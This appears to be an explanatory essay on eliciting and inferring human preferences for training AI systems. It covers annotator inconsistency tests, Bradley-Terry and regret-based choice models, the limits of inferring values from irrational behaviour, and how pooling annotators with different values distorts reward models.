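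| Non-attitude | She has no view but answers anyway | A standard reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | She forms a view from whatever comes to mind | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | She misunderstands the task or doesn't read the response | A reply that only repeats the user's message | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference | She has a view, though it may not be firm | A reply agreeing that no good person leads an insurrection | 63 and 85 |

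The idea of a non-attitude comes from Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave close to random answers when asked the same political question months apart.

To tell the four kinds apart, Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether a person's answers stay the same in four situations:

- when the same item comes up again later
- when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't
- when the options appear in the opposite order
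- when different items involve the same value.

For the first three tests, the score is the share of items on which the respondent's two answers match. Ratings out of 100 could count as matching if they differ by no more than 15 points. Changes over time are treated as a sign of non-attitudes, and changes with wording as a sign of constructed preferences. None of the tests can detect a respondent who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the designer meant "supportive".

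Failing to repeat an answer is also weak evidence when the options are close. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone who picks A over B with probability p will give two different answers to the same question with probability

2p(1 − p).

Suppose a person chooses between A and B twice, and the two choices are independent. Her answers will differ 50% of the time if she is indifferent, 39% of the time if she picks A with probability 73%, and about 10% of the time if she picks A with probability 95%. A person with a stable but mild preference will therefore often fail a test that requires the same answer twice, and one who finds the options equally good will look as if she has no view.

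### How much inconsistency the datasets contain

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues identified 683 pairs of ratings in which one person had judged responses to nearly identical prompts. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs, or 20%. But only 65 of those 136 pairs involved identical responses. In the other 71, the responses differed, so the different scores don't indicate inconsistency.

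Of the 44 pairs in which the prompt, response and model all matched, the researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine preference. This breakdown depends heavily on their judgement. They counted every inconsistent rating of a greeting as a non-attitude because they reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about one. But PRISM's participants often rated several responses side by side, so a plain greeting might deserve 100 next to a rude reply and 50 next to a warmer one.

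The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings by 100 people of how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. One researcher identified three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The average ratings for these two prompts were 80 and 65. Some raters may have taken the second request for an ordinary engineering question, in which case the wording changed what they thought the user wanted.

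Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a survey on wording, but it had only 15 participants and two pairs of prompts. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points across the two pairs, but the shift was statistically significant for only one.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

Their most striking result is that removing inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms flips the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts and moves mean ratings by 13.2 points. Both figures need qualification, starting with what they mean by inconsistent. For each harm theme, such as privacy, they calculate

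inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of her ratings.

This measure of consistency compares ratings of different prompts on the same theme, not repeated ratings of the same prompt. Suppose five prompts about privacy range from looking up a chief executive's degree to tracking an ex-partner. One person rates them 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95, and another rates them all 90. The first person will probably count as less consistent, although she may be the more careful judge.

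The more consistent half of annotators judged prompts more harmful than the less consistent half did, and the two halves' average ratings differed by 13.2 points. Removing the less consistent half would therefore shift the overall mean by only about half as much, or 6.6 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues counted the flips by repeatedly drawing five annotators and taking the majority verdict on each prompt. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. Together these make up 28 of the dataset's 150 prompts, or about 18.7%. Removing inconsistent annotators therefore seems to flip only the 17, or about 11%. That would still matter to a developer training a model on the verdicts, though some close cases would flip between any two small groups. The researchers leave open whether this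 filtering produces a better reward model.

### Building the tests into a questionnaire

Most of these problems are cheap to look for if the designer plans ahead. This procedure adapts Ghafouri and colleagues' advice:

1. Repeat 5% to 8% of the items, with at least 20 others in between. Include some with an obvious answer, which people should get right whatever their values.
2. Reword 10% to 15% of the items without changing their meaning. "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" would not be a fair pair, because the second adds a requirement.
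3. Randomise which option comes first, and record the order.
4. Offer "no opinion" as well as "about equal", and don't penalise people for using it.
5. Ask a few questions in another form, such as a price as well as a choice. Repetition alone would have missed the student's reversal.
6. Before collecting any answers, write down what will count as a failure and what to do about it.

If 10,000 ratings cost $0.50 each, repeating 5% of them adds $250 to a bill of $5,000. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per person, but even 20 give only a rough score. Someone who matches her earlier answers 80% of the time in the long run could easily score from 60% to 95% on 20 repeats. In a 40-question interview, 5% is only two repeats, which can help identify a bad question when many people answer it, but not an unreliable person.

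The plan for failures might look like this:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| One person fails several obvious items | Leave out her answers |
| Many people reverse themselves on the same item | Rewrite it, or record the preference as weak |
| A change of wording moves the average | Use both wordings equally and report both results |
| A person's choices and prices conflict | Show her the conflict and ask which to follow |
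| Consistent people disagree with each other | Ask how they understood the question |

Choosing the rule in advance matters because a designer who has seen the results can pick the one that gives the answer they wanted. In PluriHarms, for example, a developer who wanted a stricter model could get one by filtering out more of the inconsistent annotators.

### What filtering can remove

Answers that depend on context can still be informative. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that a developer can reasonably train on it. The person who scored the neutral reply about Kanye both 87 and 54 may have found it fair but unhelpful. Averaging the two scores would reflect her view better than discarding both.

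Sometimes the context changes what people have good reason to want. A long, detailed answer may be useful on a screen but tiresome when read aloud. If that partly explains why readers and listeners disagreed in Broukhim and colleagues' study, neither group was wrong, and the developer of a voice assistant should use the listeners' preferences.

Filtering can also exclude people who see both sides of a question. Imagine that 30 out of 100 annotators are certain that a borderline prompt is harmful, while the other 70 would each call it harmless 80% of the time. On average, 56% of the answers are "harmless". If the designer removes everyone who tends to waver on such prompts, only the 30 remain, and all of their answers are "harmful".

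Ghafouri and colleagues found that traits such as race, age, education and politics explained very little of the inconsistency in people's answers in PluriHarms. This is some reassurance that filtering out inconsistent participants wouldn't exclude particular demographic groups, although the analysis covered only 97 people. Filtering could still remove minority opinions, because the less consistent half judged prompts less harmful on average, and without them much of the support for a more permissive policy would be lost. It seems safer to exclude people only for failing obvious items, not for inconsistent answers on contested ones.

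If people form preferences while answering, a designer can also help them do it well. Slovic cites a proposal that survey designers should see themselves as architects, helping people build a view they can defend, rather than as archaeologists uncovering one. For the disease problem, a designer could show everyone both the lives saved and the deaths before asking for a choice.

This risks building in the designer's own view. Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviewer grew increasingly directive with students who wouldn't change their answers, so some of the later changes may have come from pressure rather than reconsideration. The travel assistant could be more neutral. If its user's choices imply that she values an hour at $40 but her stated price is $25, it could show her which flight it would book using each figure and let her keep either figure.

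## Inferring values when people do not choose as the model assumes

Suppose the travel assistant's user keeps booking the 6 a.m. flight, which costs $30 less than the one at 9. She saw both flights, and her answers pass every consistency test. She may value three more hours of sleep at less than $30. Or she may value the sleep more than that but overlook it when she books weeks ahead, then regret her choice that morning. An assistant that assumes the wrong choice rule will mistake one case for the other, however good its questions are.

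### Why behaviour alone can't separate values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function, R, and a planner, p. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, π, which specifies what she does in every situation. All her biases and errors belong to the planner. An observer can learn only the policy:

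p(R) = π.

Any reward function fits any policy, because some planner always turns one into the other. Here are four explanations of the early flights:

| What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Money, and sleep at less than $30 for three hours | Picks the best option |
| Money, and sleep at more than $30 for three hours | Overlooks sleep when booking |
| Nothing | Does what she does regardless of her values |
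| Spending money and losing sleep | Picks the option she likes least |

The last two are absurd, but they can predict her behaviour perfectly. Watching her in other situations doesn't rule them out, since someone who maximises R and someone who minimises −R act identically everywhere. Caution doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy an AI system follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

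When there are too many explanations, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. A realistic program would contain her values and biases and work out her choices from them. Adding a line that keeps the choices and discards the values produces an explanation of the third kind, and adding two minus signs produces one of the fourth. Neither needs to be much longer than the realistic program. The third may be much shorter, because it doesn't have to specify which of her choices are mistakes.

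Whether one explanation is "much longer" than another depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language that favours the realistic explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann give only informal arguments that the realistic explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. But simplicity can identify her values only if the realistic explanation is clearly simpler than the absurd ones, and the minus signs prevent that in any ordinary language.

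### Assumptions and data that help

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers need "normative assumptions" about which values are plausible or what counts as a mistake. People seem to share some of these assumptions, since they often agree that someone else is acting irrationally. An assistant could reasonably assume that people rarely choose what they like least, and that a complaint at 5 a.m. is evidence about the value of sleep, but it could not derive either assumption from her bookings.

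When a person's goal is obvious, her choices can reveal her planner. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a server trying to win a game. Because the reward is known, the server's choices can reveal beliefs about what each action will lead to. A designer could look for mistaken beliefs in such cases, then assume that the person makes similar mistakes where her values are unknown. It also helps to know what the person noticed, as with Freedman and colleagues' peanut shopper or the doctor who never looked at the ECG.

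In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask when an observer can detect a bias in someone who learns by trial and error. The observer sees the person's choices but not their outcomes. Suppose 40% of a person's stays with a hotel chain are good, and she remembers half the bad ones as good. She will remember 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 70% of her stays as good. Her bookings will follow the same pattern as those of an unbiased person whose stays are good 70% of the time, so the observer cannot tell whether she is biased.

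Confirmation bias is easier to detect, at least with an intervention. The more someone with this bias likes a hotel chain, the more readily she dismisses a bad stay. Biechy and colleagues prove that if her opinion of the chain is high enough, a long enough run of deliberately bad stays will distinguish her from an unbiased user, who will leave. The test can fail when the bias is fixed. For example, someone who overlooks some good stays but notices every bad one will react to the bad run just as an unbiased person would.

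A travel assistant could show the traveler the hotel chain's actual record and ask whether she still wants to stay there. This would be kinder than booking terrible hotels to see whether she notices, which nobody wants, but the proof doesn't cover asking her this way.

### When irrational behaviour reveals more

If the designer does know how someone errs, the errors can help reveal what that person values. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and random error, and measured how well a robot could infer the reward function from each.

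One of the environments is a five-by-five grid of slippery ice with holes and two rewards. In one example, the larger reward is worth 4 and the smaller one either 1 or 0. A rational agent takes a detour around a hole towards the larger reward in both cases, so its route reveals nothing about the smaller one. A short-sighted agent that plans only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward only when it is worth 1. A robot that knows about the five-step limit can therefore infer the smaller reward's value from the agent's route.

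In another example, an agent that plans at most four steps ahead walks to the reward at the bottom of the grid because the one at the top is beyond its planning range. Suppose the robot assumes, as in the Boltzmann model, that the agent plans all the way ahead and makes only random errors. The robot then concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one, but the agent would have taken the same route even if the top reward had been far larger.

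The pattern was similar in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, where identifying the right one would provide 2 bits of information. Drivers who planned three steps ahead revealed about 1 bit, and those who planned seven steps ahead revealed less than 0.01 bits. The far-sighted drivers merged into traffic in much the same way whatever they valued, while the short-sighted ones swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed.

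In small random environments, seven of the eight irrationalities could reveal more about a person's values than perfect rationality did, if the robot modelled them correctly. Assuming Boltzmann errors instead harmed the inference far more than the irrationalities themselves did. Sometimes the robot would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial beliefs. However, an approximate model was often good enough. The robot usually did better than under the Boltzmann assumption when it knew the kind of irrationality but not its degree, and also when it confused a fixed planning limit with a steep discount on future rewards.

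These simulated agents had one bias each, and Chan and colleagues told the robot which bias each agent had. Real people have several biases, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result means a designer can't identify them from behaviour without further assumptions.

RLHF researchers have tried the more modest correction of varying β, the assumed accuracy of an answer. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) treats bias as dependent on the context and the responses. Lowering β makes a suspect answer count for less, but it can't make the answer count as evidence for the rejected response. That would be the right correction if annotators reliably preferred the worse response because it sounded confident.

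### Do people judge the results or the decisions?

A choice rule can also be wrong about what people are comparing. When people compare two short clips of a robot's behaviour, most methods assume that they prefer the one that collects more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead prefer the clip with better decisions. They measure the quality of decisions by regret, which here means how far a clip's actions fall short of the best available. If chance plays no part,

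regret = (value of the start) − (reward collected + value of the end),

where the value of a position is the most reward the robot could still collect from there. The two choice rules are

reward sum: P(clip 1 over clip 2) = σ(reward in clip 1 − reward in clip 2),

regret: P(clip 1 over clip 2) = σ(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1),

where σ is again the logistic function.

One of their examples involves a car and a brick wall. With illustrative numbers, it looks like this:

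| Clip | Reward collected | Value of the start | Value of the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A safe car speeds at the wall until a crash is unavoidable | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| A car about to crash swerves and only scrapes the wall | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The reward-sum rule favours the first clip because the crash hasn't happened yet. The regret rule favours the second, as most people probably would. When outcomes depend on chance, Knox and colleagues judge each action by its expected result. So buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even in a clip where the ticket wins, although the reward-sum rule would favour that clip.

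They tested the rules with a game in which a van earns money by reaching a destination and loses it by hitting a sheep. Fifty people learned the payoffs and then expressed 1,812 preferences between clips. On held-out choices, the average prediction loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for reward sums and 0.69 for guessing, equivalent to giving each choice people made a probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively. Regret predicted the choices better than reward sums, but neither rule predicted them well. With small training sets, assuming regret also produced near-optimal driving more often, though both rules worked with large ones.

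The reward-sum rule has another weakness when all the clips are equally long. Adding 2 to the reward for every step does not change how any two clips compare, but it can turn a penalty of 1 per step into a reward of 1. A robot trained on the altered rewards would avoid its destination to keep collecting reward.

If people judge by regret but the designer assumes they compare total reward, the training algorithm learns how far each action falls short of the best one and treats that as the reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the consequences of this mistake. The issue is smaller for language models at present because annotators usually judge single responses, but it will matter when they compare long sequences of an agent's actions.

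### Training people to follow the rule

A designer can try to get people to choose as the model assumes, instead of looking for a model that fits how they already choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* describes tests of this idea with the same delivery game. Some participants saw each clip's reward sum or regret on the screen. Others learned to calculate one of them and practised using it. For a third group, only the question changed, from "Which path do you prefer?" to either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

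| Intervention | People per group | Closer to reward sums? | Closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the figure | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changing the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game tired people out. Untrained participants' answers were also closer to regret than to reward sums already, which left less room for improvement. Wording had unpredictable effects. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question meant to make people consider where the van ended up instead moved their answers significantly towards regret.

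Closer agreement with the rule didn't always produce a better reward function. People trained to compare reward sums did so, but the reward functions learned from their answers performed poorly. The researchers attribute this to the rule itself, which fails to identify the reward however well people are trained to follow it.

One objection to getting people to choose as the model assumes is that it shapes the answers it is supposed to collect. The researchers reply that they change only how people express their reward function, not the function itself. That is fair for the delivery game, where participants had learned what everything was worth. In most real applications, nobody knows the person's reward function beforehand and so can't check that it stayed the same. Someone who learns to add up immediate outcomes may stop counting things she cares about, such as whether the robot drove recklessly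 and got lucky.

Changing the question seems justified when the original is ambiguous. "Which path do you prefer?" doesn't say whether to judge the driving or the result, and a designer who needs one or the other should ask for it specifically. Asking about both would be better still. The researchers note that reward sums show winning a lottery is better than losing, while regret shows buying the ticket was a mistake. Training people to apply a formula is harder to defend unless they agree that it captures what they want.

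### Pooling people with different values

Annotators' combined answers may violate the assumed rule even if each annotator follows it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the answers but is missing from the model's input, such as who answered, what instructions they had and what mood they were in. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on everyone's comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave the grants out, which is slightly better for most users but much worse for those who need the money.

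If every pair is equally likely to appear, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons provably ranks options by their Borda count. An option's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the others, and ranking by it is equivalent to the voting rule of the same name.

The Borda count can differ from both average utility and majority opinion. Suppose 60% of users want a full explanation, 40% want a brief answer, and everyone chooses without error. Response A is a full explanation, B is a brief answer, and C is a clumsily worded version of B.

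| Response | Utility for the 60% | Utility for the 40% | Average utility | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
| B: brief | 1 | 3 | 1.8 | 70% |
| C: brief and clumsy | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 20% |

A has by far the highest average utility, and most users prefer it to either alternative. But the pooled model ranks B first, because B wins every comparison with C, a clumsy copy of B. Without C, the model would rank A first. The users who want A could also get it by lying. If they all claimed to prefer C to B, A would win 60% of its comparisons, C 50% and B only 40%.

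Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm using only pooled comparisons can always recover average utility. For example, if the 60% had utilities of 10, 9 and 0 for A, B and C, and the 40% had 0, 10 and 5, every comparison would come out as before, but B's average would be 9.4 and A's still 6. The Bradley-Terry ranking does match average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every option, which is plausible for moods but not for family income.

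Later researchers have changed how the comparisons are combined. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that reweighting the Bradley-Terry training loss can make the ranking respect majority preferences. That would put A first in both versions of the example, which is right only for the first. Designers can also collect more from each person. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), pairwise comparisons can't identify hidden types of annotator, and rankings of at least three responses are necessary. The earlier result that two comparisons per person are enough relied on linear utilities.

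Siththaranjan and colleagues' method estimates a range of utilities for each response instead of a single number. They tried it on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. The responses themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined. A designer can therefore treat a low figure as a sign that information is missing, such as which criterion each annotator used.

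The ranges can also make a reward model more cautious. On prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher 25.1% of the time. Scoring each response near the bottom of its range reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The same method would lower the score of response A in the example, because 40% of users get nothing from it. It is therefore better suited to a developer who wants to avoid harm than to one who wants the highest average utility.

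### Checking the choice rule

The first check is to predict choices held out from training, and to compare predicted with actual rates. Fitted to the three responses above, the Bradley-Terry model makes errors that are easy to see:

| Comparison | Actual rate | Predicted rate |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

A designer can also look for such errors without fitting a model. If the Bradley-Terry model is right, the logarithms of the odds must cancel around any loop of comparisons:

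ln odds(A over B) + ln odds(B over C) + ln odds(C over A) = 0.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, applied this test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, and found larger discrepancies than chance would produce. Xing attributes them to uneven attention. An annotator may spot a clumsy sentence at once but miss a subtle factual error, so two answers of very different quality can seem almost equally good. Pooling votes from different people can produce the same pattern, so the test shows that the rule is wrong but not why. Xing also proves that comparisons alone can't separate reward, attention and habits such as favouring a familiar format.

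A model can pass these checks and still be wrong about what people value. With only two options, a pooled model can predict the split perfectly but choose the option with the lower average utility. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators failed to notice when researchers swapped their stated preferences, and that reward models trained on the resulting labels looked normal on standard measures. A reward function can also fit any behaviour exactly by giving more reward to whatever the person does more often.

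New types of decision are harder to predict than familiar ones. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) compared economic models of risky choice with general-purpose machine learning at predicting the guaranteed amount that people consider as good as a gamble. Machine learning did slightly better on new data from the same group of participants. The economic models were more reliable across groups, but the difference almost disappeared when the groups had faced the same gambles. New people were evidently less of a problem for machine learning than new questions, so a designer should hold out whole types of question for testing, as well as individual answers.

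The most useful new decision is one where plausible choice rules disagree. For the traveller who books early flights, the assistant could compare two:

| | She doesn't mind losing sleep | She is short-sighted |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to her of the lost sleep | $20 | $50 |
| Weight she gives it weeks ahead | 100% | 40% |
| Books the 6 a.m. flight to save $30 | Yes | Yes |
| Pays $35 the night before to switch to 9 a.m. | No | Yes |

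Both rules treat the lost sleep as a $20 cost when she books, so more advance bookings won't distinguish them. Offering to let her switch for a fee the night before will distinguish them if she gives sleep its full weight by then. If she pays, the assistant has good reason to drop the first rule. But she may be giving sleep too much weight because the alarm is only hours away, so the assistant would still have to decide whether to follow the choice she makes weeks ahead or the one she makes the night before.
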